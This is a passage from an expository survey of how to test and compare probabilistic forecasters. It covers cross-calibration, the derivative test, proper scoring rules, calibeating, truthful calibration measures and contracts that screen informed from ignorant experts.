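Alice can run this test by a fixed deadline, using only daily forecasts and without restricting the possible laws. If Bob were the only forecaster, he could pass any such test that accepts true experts, even if he knew nothing, so the test depends on comparing him with an informed rival.

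### Copying the rival

Bob can't see Carol's forecast before he gives his own, but he can copy the one she gave the day before. With the morning coin toss, Carol's forecast changes overnight half the time, which leaves Bob 60 points off. Over time he falls behind faster than if he had said 50% every day.

If the same biased coin decides each day's weather, Carol gives the same forecast every day, so Bob can do well by copying her. Suppose he forecasts 0% or 100% on the first day, with equal probability, and copies Carol from the second day on. Whatever the coin's bias, his first forecast is right half the time. When it is right, he gave the outcome a probability of 1 and Carol gave it less. Their forecasts are identical after that, so he stays ahead forever. Bob therefore beats a true expert half the time, despite knowing nothing at the start.

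This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two forecasters disagreed on only one day. If Alice just wants good forecasts while both stay on, she loses almost nothing by listening to Bob. But if she dismisses Carol and the bias later changes, she will find out that she kept the wrong forecaster.

### Calibration on joint forecasts

An ordinary calibration test groups the days by one person's forecast. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, group them by everyone's forecasts at once, and call the result *cross-calibration*. Each forecaster announces an interval for the chance of rain, such as 30% to 40%. For every combination of intervals that keeps recurring, Alice calculates how often it rained on the days with that combination. If there are n equal intervals, a forecaster passes if

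|frequency of rain − midpoint of his interval| ≤ 1/(2n)

in the long run for every such combination.

Suppose there are ten intervals and Alice has 1,400 days of forecasts from Carol, who knows the true probabilities, and from Bob, who doesn't. The table labels each interval by its midpoint and gives the number of wet days in each group.

| | Carol says 15% | Carol says 85% | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
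| Bob says 35% | 75 of 500 (15%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 245 of 700 (35%) |
| Bob says 65% | 30 of 200 (15%) | 425 of 500 (85%) | 455 of 700 (65%) |
| All days | 105 of 700 (15%) | 595 of 700 (85%) | 700 of 1,400 (50%) |

The last column shows Bob's ordinary calibration record and the bottom row shows Carol's, and both are perfect. But in all four groups of joint forecasts, the frequency matches Carol's forecast, not Bob's. The days when Bob says 35% are a mixture of 15% days and 85% days, and Carol tells them apart.

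A true expert passes this test with probability one, whatever the other forecasters do. On a day when Carol says 15%, the chance of rain is about 15% whatever Bob has announced, so Alice can sort the days by his forecasts without making Carol's look less accurate. Carol doesn't need a complete theory, because Feinberg and Stewart only require her to know each day's probability once the earlier days have happened.

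If both forecasters pass, their intervals must be identical or adjacent on all but finitely many days, because one frequency can't lie in two intervals that don't touch. So if Bob is ignorant and faces a true expert, he can pass only by staying close to the truth from some day on. Feinberg and Stewart prove that, for any strategy he uses, the set of laws under which he has a positive chance of doing this is first-category, which means it is small in the topological sense that Dekel and Feinberg used.

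The proof starts from the fact that if Bob has any chance of passing, then after some finite history he is likely to stay close to the truth forever. We can change such a law only after some date, making rain certain whenever the old law gave it a chance below one half and impossible otherwise. If the intervals are narrow, no forecast can be close to both the old probability and the new one, so Bob is unlikely to stay close to the new law. But the two laws agree until that date, which can be as distant as we like. So for each finite history, the laws that suit Bob form a nowhere-dense set. Since there are only countably many finite histories, the laws under which Bob has any chance of passing are covered by countably many nowhere-dense sets.

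Al-Najjar and Weinstein's 2008 result gives an advance limit on how many days of serious disagreement Bob can survive. He also fails Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, from the same year, in finite time with high probability, but they have no bound that covers every strategy and law. However, Feinberg and Stewart's theorem covers all laws outside a first-category set (which may still contain the likely ones), while Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that for each of Bob's strategies there is some law under which he is likely to lose.

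### When neither forecaster knows anything

These guarantees assume that Carol is informed. If she isn't, the likelihood comparison will normally still pick one of the two. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, describe a fair coin with one forecaster who always puts the chance of a 1 at 60% and another who always puts it at 10%. Both are wrong, but a comparison should favour the first. If 20 tosses give ten 1s, the probability the first forecaster gave to those tosses is about 18,000 times the second's. The winner of a forecasting tournament, whether a person or an AI system, may likewise be only the least bad entrant.

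Feinberg and Stewart point out that Bob can pass the cross-calibration test on every sequence if he knows Carol's strategy, including the odds of any lottery she uses. He can then take her behaviour as given, so he faces a calibration test with extra checking rules, which he can pass by Lehrer's theorem. Although cross-calibration can fail everyone, Alice therefore can't rely on it to warn her that nobody is informed. She can hope at most to fail all the ignorant forecasters but one.

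*Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) also studies the manipulation of tests with several forecasters. The minimax argument extends to two ignorant forecasters when the test has a deadline and accepts any true expert with high probability, say at least 95%, whatever the other forecaster does.

1. If Bob knows the odds of Carol's lottery, the minimax theorem gives him a lottery of his own that passes with probability 95% on every sequence.
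2. Carol has such a lottery against any lottery of Bob's, for the same reason.
3. A theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1941, and that game theorists use to show that equilibria exist, then guarantees a pair of lotteries in which each is safe against the other.

The argument works only with a finite list of possible forecasts, so rounding may slightly reduce the 95% for both Bob and Carol. They draw separately and don't have to communicate during the test. But each must correctly anticipate the other's lottery, and if Carol is an expert, Bob's lottery no longer protects him.

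To stop two ignorant forecasters from passing together, Alice therefore has to give up either the deadline or her promise to accept every true expert. Feinberg and Stewart give up both. In their *strict* test, the intervals don't share endpoints, so a frequency of exactly 10% belongs only to the interval from 10% to 20%. Two forecasters can then both pass only if they announce identical intervals on all but finitely many days.

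Forecasters who randomise separately will find it hard to agree forever. If Bob and Carol each choose between two neighbouring forecasts with equal odds, they agree half the time, and their chance of agreeing on ten such days in a row is about one in a thousand. To agree forever, they must eventually stop randomising, or nearly so, and follow one fixed path of forecasts. But any fixed rule is calibrated only on a first-category set of sequences. So on all sequences outside a first-category set, the chance that two forecasters both pass the strict test is zero.

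The drawback is that some true experts fail. Suppose the chance of rain is always slightly below 10% and approaches 10% very quickly. Carol correctly announces the interval from 0% to 10% every day. The long-run frequency is exactly 10%, which now lies in the next interval up, so she fails. Such a case may seem contrived, and Alice might accept the risk.

Bob and Carol can pass the strict test without knowing anything if they collude. Each day they draw one forecast from the calibrated lottery and both announce it. Every joint forecast then consists of the same interval twice, so sorting by joint forecast is the same as sorting by one forecast, and the strict test becomes the ordinary calibration test. Feinberg and Stewart suggest that forecasters who could collude may not want to, for example if Alice can pay them in a way that discourages it, but they leave that question open.

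### Which comparison to use

Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, start from a practical point. If Alice rejects her only forecaster, she has to fall back on someone else or on her own intuition, which nobody has tested. So they ask how she should compare two forecasters, and let her answer "Bob", "Carol" or "undecided" after seeing the whole infinite record. They consider only prequential tests, and they want three properties:

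- *Anonymous*: if Bob and Carol swap forecasts, the verdict swaps too.
- *Error-free*: if one of them reports the true law, Alice picks the other with probability zero. She may remain undecided.
- *Reasonable*: if an event is possible under Carol's law and has probability zero under Bob's, then under Carol's law there is a positive chance that it happens and Alice picks Carol. The same applies with the names reversed.

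Their *derivative test* has all three properties. Alice picks Carol if Bob's probability for the record, divided by Carol's, tends to zero, picks Bob if the opposite ratio does, and otherwise stays undecided. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that this test is essentially the only one with all three properties. If another anonymous and reasonable test gives a different verdict with positive probability for some pair of forecasters, then it sometimes picks the wrong member of that pair.

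Neither of the tests from 2008 has all three properties. The likelihood comparison isn't error-free, because a small early lead can last forever, as it does when Bob guesses the first day's weather and then copies Carol. Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that the chance of error can be as high as one likes. For example, if Carol correctly gives rain a 99% chance on the first day, Bob says 100% and they agree from then on, Alice will wrongly pick Bob with probability 99%. If it rains, the derivative test leaves her undecided, because the likelihood ratio stays at 0.99.

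Cross-calibration is error-free but not reasonable. Suppose Bob says that rain is impossible on the first day, but it rains, and from then on his forecasts match Carol's. No finite number of days affects the test's result, so Bob and Carol pass or fail together, and Alice never picks Carol.

An error-free test has to leave Alice undecided in some cases. Suppose that every event with probability zero under Carol's law also has probability zero under Bob's. If Alice were certain to pick Carol when Carol's law is true, then the event "Alice doesn't pick Carol" would have probability zero under Carol's law, and so under Bob's, which means Alice would also pick Carol when Bob's law is true.

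The derivative test needs infinitely many days, but the 2019 paper by Kavaler and Smorodinsky has a version for any date. Alice gives Carol the rank

C / (C + B),

where C and B are the probabilities that Carol and Bob gave to the record so far, and Bob gets the rest. In the ten-day table, Carol's rank is 0.87. The ranks can serve as odds for a coin toss that decides whose advice Alice follows. As with the likelihood comparison, a fixed number of days of serious disagreement is enough. By a calculation like the earlier one, if Carol is a true expert and Bob differs from her by at least 10 points on about 890 days, then with probability 95% her rank rises above 0.95 and stays there.

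Forecasters often need data before their models work well. Someone may know that each day's weather is like a flip of the same biased coin and still have to estimate the bias. Kavaler and Smorodinsky therefore also look at tests whose verdict doesn't depend on any finite number of early days, as long as neither forecaster gave probability zero to what happened on them. The derivative test is one of these. If Alice uses a different test of this type that is anonymous and reasonable, there are pairs of forecasters from which she will pick the wrong one with probability as close to one as we like.

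Alice would prefer an *ideal* test, which always picks the informed forecaster whenever the two forecasters' laws differ. No test is ideal for every pair of forecasters. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that an ideal test exists for a given set of forecasters exactly when any two different laws in the set are *mutually singular*, meaning that some event has probability one under the first law and zero under the second. For example, the laws of coins with different biases meet this condition.

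When forecasts stay away from 0% and 100%, Alice can reach a verdict under the derivative test only if the squared daily differences between them add up to an infinite total. Suppose the weather follows a fair coin and Carol always says 50%. If Bob's forecast is too high by 40/t percentage points on day t, the total is finite and Alice never reaches a verdict. If it is too high by 40/√t points, the total grows without limit and she eventually picks Carol. Bob's forecasts approach the truth in both cases, but on day 100 he is off by 0.4 points in the first and 4 points in the second.

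Mutual singularity is a much weaker condition than Pomatto's condition for a testable paradigm. Suppose there are only two possible coins. If Bob is the only forecaster, he can guess the right coin half the time, and Alice can't tell whether he knew or was lucky. If Carol also forecasts and knows the bias, Alice will eventually identify her whenever Bob guesses wrong. When he guesses right, his forecasts are the same as Carol's.

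## What accuracy scores measure that calibration does not

Alice uses an accuracy score when she compares the probabilities Bob and Carol gave to the weather that occurred. Such a score penalises each forecast by its distance from the outcome, without first sorting the days by forecast. If the forecast is c and the outcome is a, the *Brier score* for the day is (c − a)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all days. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.22 or 1.61. The running total in Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test is Bob's total logarithmic score minus Carol's.

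Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is p gets the lowest expected score by saying p. Under the Brier score, someone with this belief who says c expects

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p. Under the logarithmic score, the expected score is −p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its slope is (c − p)/(c(1 − c)), which is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the expected score is again lowest at c = p.

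Some reasonable-looking scores aren't proper. If Alice scored forecasts by the distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 70% would expect to score 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30, which is better, by saying 100%.

### Sorting the days and labelling them

Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, describe a forecaster as doing two things. He sorts the days into bins, one for each forecast he uses, and he labels each bin with a probability. The Brier score splits exactly into a part for each:

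Brier score = calibration + refinement.

The calibration part is the average squared difference between a bin's label and the frequency of rain in that bin. (Alice's earlier calibration score used the absolute difference instead of its square, but one tends to zero exactly when the other does.) The refinement part is the average of f(1 − f), where f is the frequency of rain in a bin. It is zero if each bin contains only wet days or only dry days, and 0.25 if half the days in every bin are wet.

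Suppose it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. Here are four ways to forecast this weather.

| Forecast on odd days | Forecast on even days | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A calibration test can't distinguish a forecaster who predicts the weather perfectly from one who says 50% every day, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The test would reject the forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones, although those forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%. The forecaster in the last row is wrong every day, but anyone who noticed this could get perfect forecasts by reversing them.

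The same split explains the cross-calibration example, in which Bob said 35% or 65% and Carol said 15% or 85%. Both were perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores, 0.2275 for Bob and 0.1275 for Carol, consist entirely of refinement.

### Why a threshold fails

Alice might therefore try to accept any forecaster whose Brier score is low enough. But anyone who says 50% every day scores exactly 0.25, because (0.5 − a)² is 0.25 whether it rains or not. Bob can do this on any sequence, and an expert will do it if the weather follows a fair coin, since 50% is then correct. So Alice must either set her threshold at 0.25 or higher and accept Bob whatever happens, or set it lower and reject an expert whose forecasts are correct.

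Scores also depend on how hard the weather is to predict. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, someone who says 2% every day scores about 0.02, much better than an excellent forecaster could do where the weather is changeable. A score is informative only when compared with a benchmark for the same days, such as the score of a constant forecast or a rival. Foster and Hart recommend testing experts by the Brier score instead of calibration alone, and that advice makes sense for comparisons of this kind.

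### Correcting a forecaster without knowing the weather

A forecaster can always become calibrated by switching to the two-neighbour rule, but he would then discard his knowledge. Foster and Hart asked whether he could gain calibration without losing expertise. This is easy in hindsight. If it rained on 40% of the days when he said 70%, changing each of those forecasts to 40% removes the error and leaves the bins as they were. It is hard to do this day by day, before anyone knows the final frequencies.

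Foster and Hart say that one forecaster *calibeats* another when its Brier score is, in the long run, no higher than the other's refinement. Its Brier score is then lower than the other's by at least the other's calibration error. Their simplest method is to replace each of the other forecaster's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when that forecaster gave the same forecast.

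Suppose a fault in Carol's software swaps wet and dry, so that she announces 20% when she should say 80%, and 80% when she should say 20%. Bob now hears her forecast each day before he gives his own. He copies her the first time she uses a given number and applies the method each time she repeats it.

| Day | Carol's forecast | Earlier wet days with that forecast | Bob's forecast | Outcome | Carol's score | Bob's score |
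|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | none yet | 20% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 80% | none yet | 80% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 20% | 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 5 | 20% | 2 of 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 6 | 80% | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 7 | 20% | 2 of 3 | 67% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 80% | 0 of 3 | 0% | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 9 | 20% | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
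| 10 | 80% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.06 |

Carol's average is 0.52, of which 0.36 is calibration error and 0.16 is refinement. Bob's is 0.35, and most of that comes from the first days, when he had little information.

His early errors matter less and less because of an identity for the variance. On the i-th day in a bin, using the past frequency instead of the final one costs him 1/i of that day's squared error. In a bin with n days, the total cost is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. If Carol uses m different forecasts, Bob's score after t days exceeds her refinement by at most

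m(ln t + 1)/t.

For two forecasts, this bound is 0.016 after 1,000 days and 0.002 after 10,000. It holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if the frequencies in the bins never settle. Bob can reduce the bound to a quarter of its size by starting each bin with one imaginary day that counts as half wet. Foster and Hart show that no method can do much better.

Bob doesn't need to know anything about the weather to do this. He uses Carol's numbers only as labels, so the method would work as well if she said "a red day" and "a blue day". All the information is in how she sorts the days, which is why Foster and Hart say that expertise lies in refinement. In their example, rain very often lasts exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can put days that follow the first wet day in one bin, where it rains 90% of the time, and days that follow the second in another, where it stays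 dry 90% of the time. The refinement of each bin is 0.09.

So Alice should also be careful about what she concludes from comparing forecasters' scores. Bob gets a better Brier score than Carol, but he would have no useful forecasts to offer if she stopped forecasting.

Refinement can't serve as a test by itself either. If Bob says 50.1% one day, 50.2% the next, and never repeats a forecast, each bin contains a single day, so his refinement is zero and his whole Brier score counts as calibration error. Calibeating also fails, because there are no earlier days with the same forecast to learn from. Splitting the Brier score into refinement and calibration is informative only if the forecaster uses far fewer distinct forecasts than there are days.

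Bob's corrected forecasts may also be badly calibrated, because the past frequencies can change every day. A third forecaster could then calibeat him. Foster and Hart prevent this by having Bob run a separate two-neighbour rule for each of Carol's forecasts, which makes him calibrated and still lets him calibeat her. To calibeat several forecasters at once, he can sort the days by the combination of their forecasts, but the number of bins grows quickly. Three forecasters who each use eleven numbers can produce 1,331 combinations.

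### Faster methods and other scores

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, showed that calibeating is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem called *regret minimisation*. A forecaster's regret is the difference between his total score and the total score of the best constant forecast, chosen with hindsight. Any method with low regret becomes a calibeating method if Bob runs a separate copy of it for each different forecast Carol makes, and a lower bound on regret gives a lower bound for calibeating. If Carol makes m different forecasts over T days, the excess in total score is of order m log T under the Brier and logarithmic scores. Under bounded proper scores in general, it is of order √(mT) for yes-or-no outcomes.

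For several forecasters, they calibeat each one separately and then combine the results with a method for learning whom to trust. With N forecasters, this adds only a log N term to the total, whereas one of Foster and Hart's methods added N log T. Increasing the number of forecasters from a thousand to a million doubles the log N term but multiplies the N log T term by a thousand.

Chen and colleagues also found a method that calibeats at the best rate while keeping Bob calibrated, but his calibration error fell more slowly than it could have if calibration were his only goal. They asked whether he could achieve the best known rates for both calibeating and calibration. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) showed in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* that he can, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose Carol uses about 100 different forecasts, and Bob wants an average miss of 0.01 and a Brier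 score within 0.0001 of her refinement. Ignoring constants and logarithms, he needs about a million days, while earlier methods needed about 100 million. Hu and colleagues suggest applying such methods to neural networks, whose probabilities are often accurate but poorly calibrated.

Alice's choice of score can determine which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Carol always says 80% or 20%. Dan knows the weather for certain on 35% of days and says 50% on the others. If both are perfectly calibrated, Carol has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.1625, but Dan has the better logarithmic score, 0.45 against 0.50.

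Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper score splits into calibration and refinement. A forecaster who is calibrated under the Brier score is also calibrated under every bounded proper score. But calibeating under one score doesn't guarantee calibeating under another, because two scores can rank the same bins differently. Bob can calibeat Carol under all bounded proper scores at once by matching the refinement of the bins formed by her forecasts and his together. Foster and Hart also point out that every decision based on a forecast defines a proper score, which is the loss from acting on the forecast. Alice could therefore choose the score that fits her decisions.

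### Whether calibration measures reward honesty

A proper score gives Carol no reason to misreport what she knows, but calibration measures often give her one. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows this with weather that comes in blocks of three days. Carol knows that a fair coin decides whether it rains on the first day, that the second is always dry and that the third is always wet. If she honestly says 50%, 0% and 100% for 300 days, the number of wet days among the 100 coin days will typically differ from 50 by about four, and her calibration score will be about 0.013.

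She can bring her calibration error to zero by lying. If the coin day is wet, she also says 50% on the second day, although she knows it will be dry. If the coin day is dry, she says 50% on the third day instead, although she knows it will be wet. Each block then has one wet and one dry day in the 50% bin, so her record looks perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score has doubled from 0.083 to 0.167.

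The gain from lying is small in this example, and an honest Carol would still pass any reasonably lenient test, but the gain can be much larger. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider true probabilities drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest expert never repeats a forecast, so every day has its own bin and the ordinary calibration score is at least 1/3. Someone who always says 50% has a score close to zero. The Brier score correctly ranks the expert as better, with a lower score of about 0.241 against 0.25. Smooth calibration removes the problem with the bins, but Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing all the forecasts with their average never increases the error measured by smooth calibration or by the other calibration measures known before theirs.

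Haghtalab and colleagues set out three requirements for a measure:

- *Truthful*: an expert who knows the law gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting it.
- *Complete*: someone who correctly reports the bias of a coin has an average penalty that shrinks to zero.
- *Sound*: someone who reports the wrong bias does not.

Proper scores are truthful and sound but not complete, since the expert on the fair coin keeps scoring 0.25. The calibration measures the paper examined were complete and sound but far from truthful. The paper introduces a new measure that nearly meets all three requirements. It is the smooth calibration error on a random half of the days, averaged over all the ways of choosing those days. Carol can no longer rely on a lie today to cancel yesterday's error, because the chosen days may include only one of the two. Under this measure, her penalty for forecasting honestly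 is at most a constant multiple of the lowest penalty she could achieve.

A calibration measure can be exactly truthful if the outcomes are independent and Carol makes all her forecasts before seeing any of them. Hartline and colleagues choose a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and divide the forecasts into those below it and those above. For each group, they square the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the number of wet days. They add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of days, and average over all cut-offs. The expected result is the same quantity calculated with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus a term for the weather's randomness, which Carol's forecasts can't affect. The first part is zero if she is honest. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to questions with more than two answers, and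 warns that a truthful yes-or-no measure is no longer truthful when applied only to a forecaster's stated confidence.

If Carol sees each outcome before her next forecast, no measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for slightly stronger versions of the last two requirements. In its example, a fair coin decides the weather on the first n of 2n days, and the rest are certain to be wet. With probability 1/2ⁿ, all the coin days are dry. An honest record then contains n forecasts of 50% that were all followed by dry weather, which looks badly miscalibrated. If Carol keeps saying 50% on the wet days, her record looks perfect, so in this rare case lying makes her look better calibrated.

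But the case is so rare that the incentive hardly matters. Gokul and colleagues also construct a complete and sound measure that leaves little to gain from lying. Lying can reduce the expected penalty only by a fraction that shrinks almost exponentially as the number of days grows. To build the measure, they subtract an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

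Protecting people who act on the forecasts is harder. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) study measures that put an upper limit on the regret of anyone who follows the forecasts, whatever decision they face. They prove that no complete measure of this kind can be even approximately truthful in general. The conflict between protection and truthfulness largely disappears if small random disturbances affect each day's true probability, because it depends on decisions that change at an exact probability.

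None of these measures helps Alice catch Bob, because the minimax argument applies to any measure that gives true experts a low expected penalty under every law. Haghtalab and colleagues count this as an advantage of their measure. They show that a forecaster who knows nothing can keep the total penalty to the order of √T without randomising.

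## Contracts that ignorant forecasters would refuse

Alice doesn't have to recognise an ignorant forecaster if she can make him stay away. She can offer Bob a contract that pays him if he passes a test and fines him if he fails, and try to set the amounts so that he will sign if he is a true expert and refuse if he is ignorant.

Suppose her test accepts true experts with probability at least 95%, the reward is $1,000 and the fine is $10,000. A true expert can expect at least

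0.95 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $450.

If Bob can manipulate the test with probability 95%, he has at least a 95% chance of passing whatever the weather turns out to be, so he signs the contract even if he always assumes the worst.

If Alice raises the fine to $30,000, the expected payoff Bob can guarantee himself drops to −$550, and he may refuse the contract. An expert who has a 5% risk of failing under the law he knows will refuse it too. Only experts with a smaller risk will still sign, such as one who can predict every day with certainty. When the test has a deadline, the minimax theorem implies that Bob can guarantee himself at least as much as the expert with the lowest expected payoff, so no fine can deter him without also deterring some experts.

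The original terms work if Bob can't manipulate the test. In the coin test with 100 tosses, no lottery guarantees him more than a 21% chance of passing, so in the worst case he expects to lose at least $7,690. An expert who knows that the bias is 0.7 expects to gain about $560. This comparison assumes, as Pomatto does, that Bob judges the contract by his expected payoff under the worst law in the paradigm.

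### Payments that depend on the forecast

Alice could also make the payment depend on exactly what Bob announced and what then happened. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) asked whether any such payments could separate true experts from ignorant forecasters. To make Alice's task as easy as possible, they assumed that she is willing to pay large amounts, that a true expert always reports honestly, and that an ignorant Bob signs only if he doesn't expect to lose in the worst case.

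One of their examples covers a single day. Here are its payments to Bob for five possible forecasts. A negative number means he pays Alice.

| Bob's forecast of rain | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected payment if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30% | −0.91 | 1.19 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 1.35 | −1.15 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 1.19 | −0.91 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 1.10 | −0.40 | 1.10 |

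A true expert expects to gain whatever the chance of rain is. An ignorant Bob can lose at least 0.40 with any forecast he might choose. But if he tosses a coin and says 0% or 100%, he expects (1.10 − 0.40)/2 = 0.35 if it rains and the same if it stays dry. He signs the contract and tells Alice nothing of use. (The contract would also tempt a dishonest expert. Someone who knows that the chance is 70% expects 0.56 by saying so and 0.65 by saying 100%.)

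Olszewski and Sandroni proved that Bob has such a lottery for every contract that gives all true experts a positive expected payment. The proof uses the same game against Nature as Sandroni's theorem, with Bob's expected payment in place of his chance of passing. The result still holds if the expert knows the chance only approximately, provided that making any payment to Alice, however small, leaves him worse off by at least some fixed amount, for example because paying takes time.

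Contracts often separate people by risk when those people know their own risks. Careful drivers, for example, may choose cheap insurance with a large deductible, while careless ones prefer full cover. Bob's lottery protects him under Alice's contract too. Without it, not knowing his odds should deter him.

The result also holds for many days of data if Bob values later payments less than earlier ones and the payments for each theory are limited. Nature can defeat some of Bob's lotteries only by waiting a very long time, and a distant fine hardly worries him. If he discounts the future by 1% a day, a $10,000 fine on day 1,000 is equivalent at the start to a fine of about 43 cents. Olszewski and Sandroni's refutation contract, based on Popper's swans, deters a pessimistic Bob because he does not discount late penalties.

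### Experts who always have news

The contract in the table has to attract even an expert who believes that the chance of rain is exactly 50%. If Alice already thought rain and dry weather equally likely, this expert would tell her nothing new. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) argues that she shouldn't try to hire such people. If she wants only experts whose knowledge would help her decide, she can separate them from ignorant ones.

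Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either at most 25% or at least 75%. Alice offers Bob a bet. He chooses "rain" or "dry", wins 1 if he is right, and loses 2 if he is wrong. His expected payments are as follows.

| True chance of rain | Bet on rain | Bet on dry | Toss a coin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 25% | −1.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 50% (ruled out) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
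| 75% | 0.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| 100% | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |

An expert picks the better bet and expects to gain at least 0.25. Bob can't match this with a lottery between the bets. On a graph of expected payoff against the chance of rain, each bet is a straight line, and so is any lottery between them. All these lines pass through −0.5 at a 50% chance of rain, and a straight line that is negative there can't be positive at both 25% and 75%. The expert avoids this problem because he chooses his bet after learning which side of 50% the chance of rain is on.

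Now suppose the chance of rain can be anything between 25% and 75%. Alice must then also attract the expert who says 50%, so she has to raise the payments until his best bet has a positive expected value too. But if Bob tosses a coin to choose between the two bets, his expected payoff is the same whether or not it rains, so he can expect to gain as well. The minimax theorem extends this result to every other contract.

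Pomatto summarises the general result by saying that Alice can screen experts if and only if the set of possible laws isn't convex. For a single event, not being convex means the possible probabilities have a gap.

Whether Bob signs depends on what he believes. In the worst case he loses at least 0.5, however he randomises, so a pessimist refuses. Babaioff and colleagues describe the uninformed expert as someone who knows nothing more than Alice does. If that means he considers both sides of the gap equally likely and puts the overall chance of rain at 50%, he also expects to lose 0.5. But if he has a hunch that the chance is above two thirds, he expects to gain from betting on rain and will sign, although he knows nothing.

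The gap can be very narrow if Alice is willing to use large stakes. Suppose the chance of rain is at most 49% or at least 51%. If Bob wins $10,000 when he is right and loses $10,200 when he is wrong, an expert expects to gain at least $102, while someone who thinks the odds are even expects to lose $100. Even if Alice can't rule out any probability, this bet attracts every expert except those who put the chance of rain between about 49.5% and 50.5%, whose forecasts would hardly change an even-odds view. But Bob would also accept the bet if he had only a very small hunch about the weather.

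This is also why the condition differs from the one for tests without payments. Suppose a test of the first day's weather has to accept a correct forecast of a 25% chance of rain at least 95% of the time. Dry weather accounts for only 75 percentage points of that, so the test must also accept this forecast at least 80% of the time when it rains. The same is true of a correct forecast of 75% when it stays dry. Bob can therefore toss a coin between the two forecasts and pass at least 90% of the time, so Alice learns almost nothing about him from the result. But if his chance of passing is exactly 90%, she can offer a contract that pays 1 for passing and charges 12 for failing. An expert with a 95% chance of passing expects to gain 0.35, while Bob expects to lose 0.30. A paradigm is testable in Pomatto's sense only if Alice can bring Bob's guaranteed chance of passing close to zero, and a gap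 between his chance and the expert's isn't enough for that.

Pomatto points out that some convex paradigms are testable, including the class of learnable and predictive laws. Alice could attach a reward and a heavy fine to the test for that class, and Bob would refuse the contract if he were pessimistic and didn't discount the future. So convexity doesn't always protect Bob when the record can be as long as Alice likes, but it does where the minimax theorem applies, as it does for one event whose probability can lie anywhere in a closed range.

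### Letting ignorant forecasters sign

Alice may not mind if an ignorant forecaster signs, as long as he does her no harm. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2016), Barreras and Riascos credit this idea to Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya. They add that Sandroni developed it in *At least do no harm* (2014), which uses scoring rules to make informed experts truthful and uninformed ones harmless.

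A simple contract of this kind starts from Alice's estimate, for instance a 40% chance of rain. She pays Bob the amount by which his Brier score is better than the score of her estimate, and he pays her the difference if it is worse. An expert who knows that the chance is 70% expects to gain (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 by saying so. If an ignorant Bob says 70%, he gains 0.27 if it rains and loses 0.33 if it doesn't. Randomising doesn't help him, because a lottery over forecasts always has a worse expected Brier score than announcing their average. He can rule out a loss only by forecasting 40%. If he judges by the worst case, he will therefore repeat Alice's estimate, and she will be no worse off than without him.

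Bob can do more harm if he has a prior. If his prior puts the average chance of rain at 60%, he says 60% and expects to gain 0.04. Alice may then act on a hunch that is no better than her own estimate.

Echenique and Shmaya's version has no payments. In Olszewski and Peski's description of it in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Alice takes an action every day and has a default theory that she would use without an expert. The test passes an honest expert with probability one. If Bob passes, a patient Alice is expected to do at least as well acting on his theory as on her own.

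For example, suppose Alice thinks a coin has a bias of either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and Bob says it is 0.7. She can reject him if the long-run frequency of 1s is not 0.7. Given her beliefs, he passes only if the bias is 0.7. In that case, his forecasts were right from the first day, while she would have needed time to learn the bias.

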